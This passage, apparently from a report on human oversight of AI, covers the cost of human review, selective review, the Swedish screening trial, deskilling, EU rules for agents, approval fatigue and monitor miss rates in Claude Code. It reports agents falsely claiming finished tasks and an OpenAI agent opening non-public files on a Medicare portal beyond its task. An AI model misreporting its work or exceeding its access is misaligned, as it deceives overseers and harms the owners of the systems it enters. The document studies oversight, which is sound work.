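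Real overseers can also have information that experiments leave out. The Commission's researchers gave professionals the same six facts about each applicant that the generic AI used. A recruiter at work can also phone a former employer or notice that a gap in someone's career matches the closure of a local factory, so the experiment may underestimate what a well-informed recruiter can contribute. Its results apply better to recruiters who have only the information the program uses, as is the case at many employers.

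Other differences make oversight harder in daily work than in the experiments. The professionals in the Commission's experiment made 12 choices each, while a recruiter may make hundreds in a week under pressure to fill vacancies. The experiments described here recorded answers to cases that were not urgent, and none measured whether someone could stop an automated process before it did harm, the last of the four steps.

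Daily work also provides less feedback than an experiment, after which researchers can count every missed error. A supermarket chain learns how the people it hired perform, but not how those it rejected would have done. Its ordinary records therefore don't show when the program ranked a good applicant for shop manager too low and the recruiter failed to notice.

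## When human review is worth its cost

A supermarket chain that uses a hiring program has to decide how many applications its recruiters should check, though it rarely knows exactly how many of the program's mistakes they catch. Review takes time and can introduce new mistakes. Whether it is worthwhile depends on how often the program is wrong, how well the recruiters correct it, and how much harm each kind of mistake does.

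### What automation gains and what review adds

The most obvious gain from automation is speed. Recruiters who spend six minutes on each application need 300 hours to read 3,000 of them, while a program can rank them in minutes. The employer pays for fewer hours, and applicants get an answer sooner.

Software can also be more consistent. Two recruiters may disagree about the same CV, or one recruiter may judge it differently on another day, but a program with fixed settings can give it the same score every time. Its mistakes are just as consistent. If it wrongly marks down career gaps, it harms every applicant it screens who has one, whereas a recruiter with the same bias harms only the applicants whose files she reads.

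Sometimes the program is also more accurate than the people who check it, as the AI was in the European Commission's lending experiment. Reviewers then correct some of the program's errors but overturn some of its correct results.

### The break-even point

As explained earlier, the error rate after review depends on the AI's error rate *p*, the detection rate *d* and the false override rate *f*:

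*p*(1 − *d*) + (1 − *p*)*f*

Suppose an AI system makes 10,000 decisions and 5% are wrong. Reviewers correct 60% of the errors but wrongly change 3% of the correct decisions. Of the 500 original errors, 200 remain, and the reviewers add 285 new ones, leaving 485. At six minutes per decision, the review takes 1,000 hours and reduces the number of errors by 15, which is about 67 hours for each error.

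Now suppose a better program is wrong only 0.5% of the time and the reviewers work exactly as before.

| AI error rate | AI errors | Missed by reviewers | Introduced by reviewers | Errors after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 500 | 200 | 285 | 485 |
| 0.5% | 50 | 20 | about 299 | about 319 |

With the better program, review multiplies the number of errors by more than six. Review removes as many errors as it adds when *pd* = (1 − *p*)*f*. It therefore reduces errors only if the false override rate *f*, the share of correct results that the reviewer wrongly changes, is below *pd*/(1 − *p*). That limit is about 3.2% for the first program and 0.3% for the second, better one.

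These numbers are illustrative, and measured rates vary widely. The formula also treats all errors as equally harmful. If a wrongful rejection denies an applicant a job, while a wrong override only gives a weak candidate an interview, the chain may reasonably accept more errors in total to reduce wrongful rejections.

### Choosing which cases to review

In selective review, the chain sends only some outputs to a person. *Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop Abstention*, a July 2026 benchmark study, traces the idea to Chow's rejection rule, under which a classifier declines to answer when it is too uncertain and leaves the case to an expert.

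To decide whether one case deserves review, the chain can compare the expected harm with and without it. Here *p* is the probability that the AI is wrong about this particular case. *H* is the harm of an AI error, *K* the harm of a wrong override and *c* the cost of the review, all in the same unit, such as euros. Without review, the expected harm is *pH*. With review, the chain bears the harm of missed errors, the harm of wrong overrides and the cost of the reviewer's time:

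*p*(1 − *d*)*H* + (1 − *p*)*fK* + *c*

Review is worthwhile if this is less than *pH*. Subtracting *p*(1 − *d*)*H* from both sides gives the rule:

*p* · *d* · *H* > (1 − *p*) · *f* · *K* + *c*

The left side is the expected harm that review prevents. Suppose the chain puts the cost of a wrongful rejection at €1,000, a wrong override at €500 and six minutes of a recruiter's time at €5, with the same detection and false override rates as before. If the program has a 10% chance of being wrong about an applicant, review prevents €60 of expected harm and costs €18.50, so a recruiter should read the file. If the chance is 1%, review prevents only €6 and costs almost €20. The two sides are equal when the chance of error is about 3.3%.

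Selective review can have benefits well beyond saving time. Suppose the 500 errors in the first example are unevenly spread, with 320 among the 1,000 applicants for whom the program's confidence is low and 180 among the other 9,000, for whom its confidence is high.

| Policy | Files reviewed | Errors left |
|---|---|---|
| No review | 0 | 500 |
| Review everything | 10,000 | 485 |
| Review only the uncertain files | 1,000 | about 328 |

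Reviewing only the files with uncertain results takes a tenth of the time needed to review every file and leaves far fewer errors, because recruiters no longer change correct results in the other files. This assumes that recruiters are equally good at reviewing both kinds of file. A badly scanned CV may be hard for recruiters to read too. If so, they will catch a smaller share of the errors in the files they are given to review.

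*Risk Is Not Review Value* (2026) similarly argues that the priority of reviewing an AI-generated answer should depend on both how likely an error is and what a person can do about it. The chain might return an unreadable CV to the applicant and save the recruiter's time for files where her review can help.

Whether human review is worth its cost depends partly on the reviewer's accuracy. *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift* (2026) reports a simulation in which an environmental AI system was right 92.7% of the time on its own. Sending its doubtful cases to a reviewer who was right 95% of the time raised overall accuracy to 93.6%, but a reviewer who was right 90% of the time lowered it to 91.3%. Many evaluations of systems that send cases to a reviewer assume the reviewer is always right, so they overstate what review can achieve.

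Review also causes more delay when files pile up, because an hour spent on one applicant holds up all the others. *Queue & AI* (2026) models this congestion and finds that the threshold for checking an output should rise as reviewers' time becomes scarcer. The same file might then warrant review in a quiet week in February but not in a busy week before Christmas. This is efficient for the chain, but it is hard to explain to the applicant.

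### A test with fact-checkers

In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025) tested selective review with US adults recruited online, who judged whether statements taken from Wikipedia were true. Participants could look things up and earned a bonus for each correct answer. The AI, OpenAI's GPT-4o, estimated the probability that each statement was true without internet access.

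| Arrangement | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| People without the AI's estimate | 68.9% |
| People with the AI's estimate for every statement | 72.3% |
| AI alone | 73.3% |
| AI decides when confident; people decide the rest without its estimate | 74.7% |
| AI decides when confident; people decide the rest with its estimate | 74.9% |

The best arrangement let the AI decide whether a statement was true when its estimated probability of truth was below 33% or above 69%, and left the rest to people. This took less than half as much human time per statement as having people judge everything with the AI's help. Showing people the AI's estimates for the remaining statements made almost no difference, because uncertain estimates provide little information.

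People did worse than the AI on statements it was confident about, even when they could see its estimate. Agarwal and colleagues attribute this mostly to people's overconfidence in their own information. In the first stage, 29% of the statements that participants rated as definitely false were true. Participants also spent about 40% less time on a statement when the AI was certain it was true than when it was completely unsure, yet they still overruled the AI too often.

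These participants were laypeople who took about 45 seconds per statement, so professional fact-checkers might add more. But an earlier experiment with radiologists, by Agarwal, Moehring, Rajpurkar and colleagues, reached a similar conclusion. It found that unless doctors can learn to use the AI's predictions better, it is best to assign most cases to either the doctor or the AI alone, and rarely to a doctor with AI assistance.

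### Bad estimates, rare disasters and hidden groups

The review rule depends on an accurate estimate of *p*. An AI's confidence is calibrated if, for example, it is right in about 99% of the cases where it reports 99% confidence. Suppose the hiring program reports 99% confidence for a set of CVs but is right about only 90% of them. The chain would not review these CVs, although a 10% chance of error is well above its threshold. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026), a theoretical paper, warns that confidence can also be calibrated at the wrong level. A program's confidence may be calibrated for each word on a payslip but not for getting the whole payslip right.

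*A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration* (2024) proves that even perfectly calibrated confidence isn't enough on its own to determine whether to follow the person or the AI when they disagree. Simple strategies, such as always following whichever is more confident, can do worse than the less accurate of the two. The chain also needs to know how recruiters perform on the files that the program finds difficult, which it can learn only by testing the recruiters on those files.

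When errors are rare but catastrophic, it is hard to tell whether review is worth its cost. Suppose one in every 100,000 doses an insulin pump proposes would be fatal, and the hospital values the harm at €10 million. A reviewer who catches 60% of these errors would prevent €60 of expected harm per dose, which could justify a quick check. If the true rate is one in a million, the benefit is only €6. The hospital can hardly measure this rate, since it would need about 300,000 doses without a fatal error to be 95% confident that the rate is below one in 100,000. A nurse who approves tens of thousands of safe doses is also unlikely to catch 60% of the fatal ones. A maximum dose that the AI cannot exceed is a better safeguard here than a reviewer.

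An average can also hide errors concentrated in one group. Suppose 200 of 10,000 applicants have Polish school certificates, and the program is wrong about 60 of them and about 40 of the other 9,800. Its overall error rate is 1%, so the chain reviews nobody. Yet the program is wrong about 30% of the applicants with Polish certificates, and if the chain calculated *p* separately for them, the rule would send them all to a recruiter. The program's confidence may not reveal the problem, because software can misread a grade and still report high confidence.

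### Why random sampling is still needed

If recruiters see only the files that the program flags, the chain learns nothing about errors in the rest. People therefore also need to check some randomly chosen files, including those with the program's highest confidence scores. *Principled Human-AI Collaboration in Agentic Workflows* (2026) derives a lower bound on the expert evaluation needed to support safe automation. An organisation can't reduce that work to zero and still know that its automation meets its experts' standards.

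States check for errors in SNAP, a US food-benefit programme, by drawing a random sample of households each month. Auditors re-examine the files, interview the recipients again and collect new information. In *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI*, Chohlas-Wood (2026) simulated a cheaper way to correct mistakes before payment, in which AI flags specific discrepancies for a reviewer. Under the study's main assumptions, choosing cases by statistical risk scores alone cost about seven times as much as combining the scores with AI flags.

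The size of that saving depends on assumptions that nobody has tested in a benefits office. Chohlas-Wood assumed that AI would flag 80% of the errors visible in a file, that 80% of its flags would be right, and that checking a flag would take five minutes. The simulation also accounted for errors that AI can't find in a file. AI can flag a wage that a caseworker copied incorrectly from a payslip, but not income from a job that the applicant never mentioned, which an auditor might find by interviewing the household.

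A sample has to be large to show that errors are rare. If a random sample of *n* cases contains no errors, the true error rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, at 95% confidence. A clean sample of 300 files is therefore compatible with an error rate of 1%. To show that the rate is below one in 1,000, the chain would need about 2,995 error-free files, as *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* calculates. It would need more if the files resembled one another, for instance because many applicants had used the same CV template.

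Random sampling can also miss small groups. A sample of 300 from the 10,000 applicants would include only about six with Polish certificates. The chain could check 100 of them instead and give them less weight when it calculates the overall error rate. But it has to suspect in advance that the group matters, so complaints from applicants remain useful.

### One reader or two in Swedish breast screening

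The best evidence for selective review in practice comes from a Swedish trial of breast screening, whose full results appear in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026). Between April 2021 and December 2022, the researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported screening or to standard screening, in which two radiologists read every mammogram.

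In the AI group, the software gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read examinations with scores of 1 to 9, and two read those with a score of 10, according to *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*. The software also helped the radiologists find suspicious areas. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* reports that about 90% of examinations went to a single reader. That alone would reduce the average number of readings per woman from 2 to 1.1, a 45% cut, which is close to the reduction the trial measured.

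The table combines the final results with the detection and workload figures in *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a systematic review.

| Outcome | With AI | Two radiologists, no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Share of all cancers that screening found | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| False alarms among women without cancer | 1.5% | 1.5% |
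| Cancers diagnosed between screenings, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Reading workload | 44.2% lower | – |

The trial's main outcome was the number of cancers diagnosed between screenings, because these include tumours that the readers missed. The rate was 12% lower with AI, but the confidence interval runs from 35% lower to 18% higher. The trial was designed to test whether AI-supported screening is not much worse on this measure, and the result supports that claim but does not show that it is better. The evidence that AI-supported screening found more cancers at screening is stronger.

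This result supports selective review. The second radiologist's time did more good on the highest-scoring tenth or so of examinations than it would have done spread over all of them. But the software in the trial both sorted the examinations and helped radiologists read them, so we can't tell from the results how much of the improvement came from each.

At least one radiologist read every examination in the trial, so it is not evidence for removing radiologists. In a separate retrospective study, the version of the software used in the trial gave its highest score to 87.1% of the cancers that screening had found. If nobody had read the examinations with lower scores, about one in eight of these cancers would have been missed. A newer version raised the share to 93.5%, so a clinic that updates its software should also reconsider which examinations need a second reader.

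### Loss of skill

Review may also become less effective if people lose skill by relying on AI. The most discussed evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and removes adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) examines four Polish centres that began using AI to find adenomas in late 2021, switching it on for some days and off for others.

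The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before and the three months after AI was introduced. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. They found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients before the introduction and in 22.4% of 648 patients afterwards, a fall of six percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). With the AI switched on, they found at least one in 25.3% of patients.

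The study was observational, so something other than AI may have caused the fall. The number of colonoscopies, including those with AI, rose from 795 to 1,382, mainly because Poland suspended its screening programme and the centres took more patients from their waiting lists. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), the AI researcher Venet Osmani suggested that doctors might have found fewer adenomas because they were busier or more tired. Osmani also questioned whether doctors with an average of over 27 years' experience could lose a skill within three months, or had merely changed their habits.

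Patients in the later period were also slightly younger and more often male, although the fall remained after the researchers adjusted for age and sex. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, notes that the study lacked data on how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel, which can strongly affect how many adenomas they find. The centres with the highest detection rates beforehand had the largest falls, which can happen by chance when an unusually good period ends.

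A later Norwegian trial found no loss of skill after doctors stopped using AI. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period of AI use. Experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm in 28.3% of patients before they used AI and 27.2% after they stopped. The rate for inexperienced doctors rose from 31.9% to 39.5% with AI, then fell to 36.3% without it. After adjustment for differences between patients, their final rate was no better than their first.

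The two studies don't directly contradict each other. When researchers measured the Polish doctors' work without AI, those doctors were still using it on other days, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss may be temporary. They also counted larger polyps, not adenomas, and some of the inexperienced doctors did few colonoscopies in the last phase. A three-year Japanese study found no decline either, but its researchers caution in *Reply to Henry and East* that the evidence doesn't yet allow definite conclusions.

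Loss of skill is therefore plausible but not established. Still, even a small decline can change whether review is worthwhile. In the first example, reviewers had to catch at least 57% of the AI's errors to make up for the 285 they introduced. If their detection rate fell by a fifth, from 60% to 48%, total errors would rise from 485 to 545, and the chain would do better without review.

The Polish doctors did some of their work without AI, and their results still got worse. The chain should therefore have recruiters review some files without AI and also measure how well they do on those files, so that it knows whether the practice is working.

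### The case for full automation

If reviewers add more errors than they remove, the simplest answer is to stop reviewing. The case for stopping becomes stronger as AI improves, because the break-even false override rate falls with the AI's error rate. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) similarly finds, in a theoretical model, that beyond some level of capability the AI does better alone than with human help if people double-count information they share with it. For example, a recruiter might like a CV, see that the program rates it highly too, and count these as two independent opinions although both rest on the same document. People who combined the information perfectly would always add something.

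Agarwal and colleagues estimated in August 2026 what would happen in their fact-checking task if GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model of mid-2026, replaced GPT-4o. The best design still sent some statements to people but was only negligibly more accurate than full automation. They didn't run the experiment again with the new model, so the estimate assumes that people would respond to its predictions as they had to GPT-4o's. The researchers also checked the labels on 50 statements, and they disagreed with three and couldn't settle another three. Label errors like these make it hard to tell when a very accurate model is wrong.

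In ScreenTrustCAD, a Swedish breast screening study, AI alone detected 98% as many cancers as two radiologists (confidence interval 93% to 104%). A country with too few radiologists could reasonably consider full automation for some examinations, especially if women would otherwise wait months for a result.

For decisions like these, routine review of every case is hard to defend on grounds of accuracy. An organisation that requires it anyway should be clear that the review serves another purpose, such as having a person who can explain the decision. In the EU, the law may also require human involvement. Article 22 of the GDPR would prevent the chain from fully automating its rejections unless an exception applied.

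The arguments against routine human review are much weaker when applied to appeals, audits and the power to stop a system. An appeal takes up recruiters' time only when an applicant asks for one, and the applicant can often point to the mistake.

Audits can reveal that a program has become less accurate since the provider tested it. Suppose an update raises the better program's error rate from 0.5% to 5%. A random sample of 300 files would then contain about 15 errors instead of one or two, enough to show that something has changed. At half an hour per file, the audit takes 150 hours, compared with 1,000 hours for reviewing all 10,000 decisions at six minutes each. The audit doesn't help applicants the program has already rejected unless the chain reopens their files.

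The power to stop a program matters because software repeats its mistakes. A careless recruiter might mishandle a few hundred files in a month, while a faulty program can reject every applicant with a Polish certificate in all the chain's shops on the same day. One person who stops the program can prevent thousands of errors, even if they are no better than it at judging a single CV.

Stopping the program is much easier if someone can do its work in the meantime. If a chain has dismissed all its recruiters, its vacancies will stay open until the provider has fixed the fault, and managers under pressure to fill them may switch the program back on too early. If the chain kept a few recruiters to handle appeals and audits, they would still read applications every week and could take over the most urgent vacancies.

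## Overseeing AI agents

A program that ranks job applicants gives a recruiter a ranking that she can accept or change. An AI agent, which carries out a task through many actions with little human direction, might read the applications, question the applicants, book interviews and write to everyone it has rejected. Rules written for one output and one reviewer are hard to apply to so many actions.

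Overseeing agents is difficult partly because they take so many actions. If an agent takes eight actions for each of 300 applicants, a recruiter who spends a minute on each action needs 40 hours to check all 2,400. Small error rates also add up. If each action independently has a 99% chance of being right, a chain of 20 actions is free of errors only 82% of the time.

Some actions are also impossible to undo. The recruiter can correct a ranking, but she can't take back a rejection that an applicant has already read. The agent may pass part of the work to another company's agent, which leaves her with a summary from a system she knows nothing about. The provider may also not know what the agent will be used for when selling it. It can sell an agent for general office work, and the supermarket chain can later decide to use it for screening CVs.

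Harm can also build up across actions that each look reasonable. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that manages a research-group leader's correspondence. Each time the agent declines a meeting, it has a good reason, such as a full calendar. But over a week it turns away a disproportionate number of students, because they tend to ask at short notice. The group leader might approve each refusal and still object to the pattern.

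### From instruction to rejection email

According to *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026), recruitment agents typically screen CVs, rank candidates, question them by chat, schedule interviews and draft emails. The table follows such an agent after a manager at the chain asks it to find six candidates for a shop manager's job by Friday.

| Step | What a person can still do |
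|---|---|
| The manager gives the instruction | Set limits, such as no rejection without approval |
| The agent plans the task | Read the plan and reject it |
| It reads the CVs and has another agent check the certificates | Open the originals and correct a misreading |
| It questions applicants by chat | Pause the chat or talk to the applicant herself |
| It ranks the applicants | Change the ranking |
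| It books interviews with the top six | Add an applicant or cancel a booking |
| It drafts the rejection emails | Hold the emails |
| It sends them | Apologise and reopen the application |

A person can prevent the most harm by stepping in early, but that is also when there is the least evidence of a problem. Suppose the second agent misreads a Polish school certificate. The mistake happens several steps before the rejection email is ready, and the email looks normal. The recruiter can catch the mistake only if she sees the certificate and the ranking beside the draft. Even so, the check before sending is the most important one, because it is the last at which the applicant has lost little or nothing.

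Holding one email does not have to stop the whole process. Nannini and colleagues recommend software that traces which actions depend on the held one and lets the others continue. If the recruiter doubts one rejection, the agent could book the five strongest candidates and keep the sixth place open until she decides.

### Agents under the AI Act

The AI Act doesn't define "agent", and an agent's risk class depends on its use. A recruitment agent is high-risk under Article 6, while an agent built the same way to summarise meeting notes is subject only to transparency duties.

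General-purpose agents are harder to classify. Under the Commission's draft guidelines, a provider can keep such an agent out of the high-risk class only by consistently excluding high-risk uses. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) explains that a customer that then turns the agent into a high-risk system becomes its provider under Article 25(2), as amended in 2026. The original provider must give the new one technical documents, known failure modes and access for testing, unless it had clearly specified that nobody should adapt the system in this way. By telling an office agent to rank applicants, the chain could therefore take on a provider's duties without the information it needs to fulfil them.

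Gardhouse and colleagues also doubt that Article 14 can work for agents. The abilities it lists depend on a person being able to follow the system's behaviour in real time and to halt or reverse it. An emergency shutdown triggered by certain events works only if someone has anticipated those events. Reversal requires an earlier safe state, which no longer exists after 294 people have read their rejections.

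They find Article 26 weak too. They read it as requiring a deployer to assign competent people but not to put the provider's oversight measures into practice, because the duty to follow instructions doesn't clearly extend to complex mechanisms. Baum and colleagues read the article more broadly and suggest that setting an agent's limits could be part of the deployer's duty. The broader reading is more convincing when the instructions describe a specific mechanism, since Article 13 requires them to cover oversight measures. If the instructions are vague, the objection to Article 26 still applies.

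The three analyses also differ on whether the current law can work. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that policymakers must change course soon, because the Act assumes systems with clear boundaries, stable risks and well-defined roles. Nannini and colleagues think the Act already covers agents in principle, and set out twelve steps for providers to comply. However, they conclude that a high-risk agent can't meet the requirements if its behaviour drifts in ways its provider can't trace. For example, an agent with a memory might gradually start to favour applicants who answer its messages within an hour, although nobody planned or tested this. To detect this, the provider would have to save the agent's tools, memory and rules at intervals and compare the agent's behaviour with the behaviour originally assessed.

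Baum and colleagues consider Article 14 compatible with AI agents if people set limits in advance. They would postpone high-risk uses that can't meet their conditions, but they leave open whether such uses would also break the law.

None of the three expects a person to supervise every action. Their disagreement depends largely on whether engineers can make agents traceable. If they can, Article 14 is worded generally enough to allow new forms of oversight. If they can't, the Act can protect people only by keeping some agents off the market, and it won't do that for recruitment agents before December 2027.

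### Limits before the run, inspection afterwards

In anticipatory oversight, a person sets the conditions under which an agent may act, lets it work, and then inspects what it did and revises the conditions. It develops the idea, described earlier, of overseeing a system by setting limits beforehand. Baum and colleagues call the written conditions a "normative agenda" and divide its contents into four kinds. For the recruitment agent, they might read as follows:

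- Purpose: find six suitable candidates by Friday, but miss the deadline if there are too few.
- Boundaries: read applications and draft emails, but don't send rejections.
- Considerations: a career gap is not a sign of low commitment.
- Escalation triggers: ask the recruiter about any certificate that is hard to read.

The escalation triggers bring a person back during the run, so anticipatory oversight adds to real-time intervention and doesn't replace it.

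Inspection can reveal expectations that the recruiter never wrote down. She might find that the agent rejected 11 of 12 applicants who asked for part-time hours. No rule forbade this, so she adds one. But those applicants have already been rejected, and the new rule helps them only if the chain reopens their files. Baum and colleagues suggest testing a draft agenda in simulated runs first. The chain could use last year's applications, so that no one loses a job because of the test.

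Nannini and colleagues point out that telling a model not to delete files is not a security control, because the model may not comply. The provider should instead withhold the ability to delete them. An agent that summarises emails needs permission to read them, but not to send or delete them. Similarly, the chain's agent should have no access to the function that sends rejections until the recruiter releases them.

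Baum and colleagues add three conditions for the technology. It must represent reasons and exceptions as well as flat rules, keep records that a person can read, and put revisions into effect before the next inspection. A million machine-readable justifications would fail the second condition even if each were correct. Baum and colleagues believe today's agents don't yet meet these conditions. They cite a test of working agents by Shapira and colleagues, in which some agents reported that they had finished a task when the system's state showed they had not. An inspector therefore needs records from the mail server and the applicant database, not just the agent's account of its work.

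The proposal could also create an illusion of control, as its proponents concede. The chain could write an agenda once and file an inspection report every month without changing anything. Doing the work properly requires regular attention from someone with time to read long records, and it's still unclear how well people can inspect a growing number of them. The analysis also covers only one person supervising one or more agents. It doesn't settle who is responsible when several people share the supervision or when agents negotiate with one another, as the chain's agent might with a job agency's.

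### Which actions need a person

An organisation can divide the work between people and agents in several ways. The table compares five of them for the recruitment agent.

| Arrangement | What the recruiter does | Main strength | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval of each action | Answers 2,400 requests | She can stop any action | Approval becomes a habit |
| Approval of consequential actions | Approves interviews and rejections | She concentrates on what affects applicants | Someone must predict which actions matter |
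| Fixed permissions | Decides in advance what the agent can access | They work when nobody is watching | The agent can still misuse a permitted action |
| Automated monitoring with escalation | Handles the cases that a monitor flags | It keeps up with the agent | She doesn't see what the monitor misses |
| Later audit | Examines records of past runs | It reveals patterns | It comes too late to prevent the harm |

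Data on programming agents suggest that having a person approve each action, which Spain's AI agency recommends for high-risk uses, works badly when there are many requests. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of Claude Code, its programming agent, approve 97% of requests to take an action. Most of those requests are probably harmless, so the figure alone doesn't prove carelessness. But the same users reject 39% of the plans that the agent presents. Plans give users more to disagree with, and users may also read them more carefully because they see fewer of them.

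An experiment gives stronger evidence of approval fatigue, the tendency to approve requests without reading them after seeing too many. Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers work with the agent and replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it in 13.6% of cases. They caught about 17% of these commands early in a session but about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automated check blocked 89% of the same commands, however long the session had lasted.

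The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than ordinary users. Anthropic also sells the product and published the results to explain why it was making the automated check the default. It doesn't report how many harmless commands the check blocks. Still, the gap is very large, and having a person review every action as well would have added almost nothing. The testers caught only six commands that the check missed, so requiring approval from both would have stopped 943 of the 1,053 commands, or 89.6%, compared with 89.0% for the check alone.

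Experienced users seem to move away from step-by-step approval. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, a report on an Anthropic study from February 2026, says that new users let Claude Code run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, and that people allow it more autonomy as they gain experience. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic's Claude Code* adds that experienced users interrupt the agent more often, although The Decoder describes the increase as small. These users are moving from human-in-the-loop to human-on-the-loop oversight. That is reasonable for a programmer who can restore an earlier version of a file, but a recruiter can't take back an email the agent has already sent to an applicant.

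Automated monitors can help overseers by checking every action and passing on the doubtful ones. When the monitor in Claude Code blocks an action, it usually lets the agent look for a safer way to continue, but it returns to manual approval after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session. It missed 7% of the attacks that the safety company Apollo Research devised to test it, down from 12% before improvements. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026), the UK AI Security Institute reported that frontier models are becoming harder to oversee, so organisations should retest their monitors whenever they change models.

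Singapore's guidance combines several of these arrangements. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from the infocomm and media regulator IMDA, describes continuous human oversight of all agent activity as impractical at scale. It sets out four levels of involvement. A person may approve every action, approve significant steps while working alongside the agent, approve only critical steps such as large payments, or observe and perhaps audit later. The framework recommends checkpoints that require human approval for high-stakes or irreversible actions. The digital ministry MDDI's announcement, *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, also mentions restricting agents to approved services.

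IMDA also advises organisations to audit the oversight itself, for instance by tracking how often people override the agent and how quickly they respond. If the recruiter spent four seconds on each rejection and approved 97% of them, the chain would know that the checkpoint wasn't working. The same approval rate would be much less worrying if the recruiter spent six minutes on each file.

Requiring approval only for consequential actions saves less time in recruitment than in programming, because every rejection matters to the applicant. If 300 people apply and six are interviewed, the agent drafts 294 rejections, and the recruiter needs about 29 hours to review them at six minutes per file. She could review only some of the files, but the agent alone would then reject the other applicants, which Article 22 of the GDPR generally prohibits. The agent can save the chain time on reading, scheduling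 and writing, but much less on deciding whom to reject.

The chain should therefore block the agent from sending rejections, give the recruiter enough time to approve them, and use a monitor to flag unusual cases. An analyst should then audit the results for patterns.

### The Medicare portal incident

On 18 June 2026, an OpenAI agent entered a restricted statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Officials said the agent was working on a health research task, according to Health Tech World's *OpenAI agent hacks government health portal* (2026). *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) reported that the agent accessed both public and non-public files. OpenAI's review found no evidence that the agent had reached individual patient or client records.

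OpenAI told Services Australia, the government agency concerned, about the Medicare portal access on 10 September, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Notified Services Australia Months After Medicare Portal Access* (2026). That was 84 days after it happened. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese criticised the delay and complained to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, according to Kobie (2026) in *Australian prime minister says it took 'way too long'*. The incident may have affected three other government systems, according to Hollingworth (2026) in *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare "unacceptable"*. The public learned of it about two weeks after the agency did, and Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) later described emails and texts that showed delays and worries in Canberra.

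The limits on the agent failed when it opened non-public files, which its research task gave it no right to do. A list of approved websites might not have been enough, since the portal also held public files that a health researcher could properly use. The agent's access would have had to be limited to those public files, with a monitor to halt the run if it went further. Having a reviewer approve each action would have helped only if the reviewer had noticed one improper request among many ordinary ones.

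OpenAI's failure to warn Services Australia for 84 days was a separate problem. OpenAI could stop its own agent, but Services Australia was better placed to judge how sensitive the files were and to secure the portal.

The AI Act's rules for deployers might not have solved this problem even if they had applied. They require deployers to report to the provider and the authorities, but not to the owner of a computer system that an agent has entered. An agent that researches health statistics also might not be classed as high-risk. An organisation that uses agents should therefore decide before the first run whom outside the organisation it will notify and within how many hours.

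## How oversight is tested and enforced

A supermarket chain can name its overseers, train them and give them a working stop button without knowing whether they would catch a wrongful rejection. An inspector can check the names, training records and button in an afternoon, but testing what the overseers would catch requires giving them files with known mistakes and counting how many they find.

### Checklists and empirical tests

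*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) describes methods ranging from a checklist to an empirical test. The checklist turns Article 14 of the AI Act into items an auditor can tick, such as whether a stop button exists and whether someone has told the overseer, for example a recruiter, about automation bias. In the empirical test, overseers monitor a system for a set time while researchers record whether they detect wrong outputs, intervene when necessary and override correctly.

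A checklist is cheap, and auditors already use the method for other product rules. It also quickly finds some serious faults, such as a missing stop button, that can be identified without an experiment. But a company can tick every item and still employ overseers who catch no errors. The list is also hard to finish. Including training, for example, raises the question of which skills it must cover, then how long a shift may last, and Langer and colleagues see no natural end to such questions. It is unclear, too, how often a company should repeat the check.

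The empirical test measures what the law is meant to achieve, and a provider can use it to compare two versions of a screen. It requires people who know how to run user studies, which a small company may not have. Its results may not apply to other kinds of work. A safety driver has to stay alert for hours, while a recruiter needs judgement about fairness, so a study of one is a poor guide to the other. Results can also go out of date whenever the provider updates the software or the deployer hires new staff.

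Langer and colleagues suggest running an empirical test when a checklist gives unclear results. But a checklist can give a clear result that is wrong, and a company that ticked every box would never be tested. It would be better to base the decision to test on how much the provider relies on the overseer. If the provider assumes in its risk assessment that recruiters will catch 90% of the program's mistakes, it should have to show that they can.

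Companies need to know what counts as a pass, but the draft European standard prEN 18229-3 sets no numerical thresholds. Langer and colleagues warn that without testable standards, almost any oversight arrangement could count as compliant, especially if auditors accept a justification written afterwards.

### Why a 1% override rate is ambiguous

Many companies could use their existing records to calculate an override rate, the share of outputs that overseers change. Suppose the chain's recruiters change 100 of the program's 10,000 results, a rate of 1%. At least three very different situations could produce that rate.

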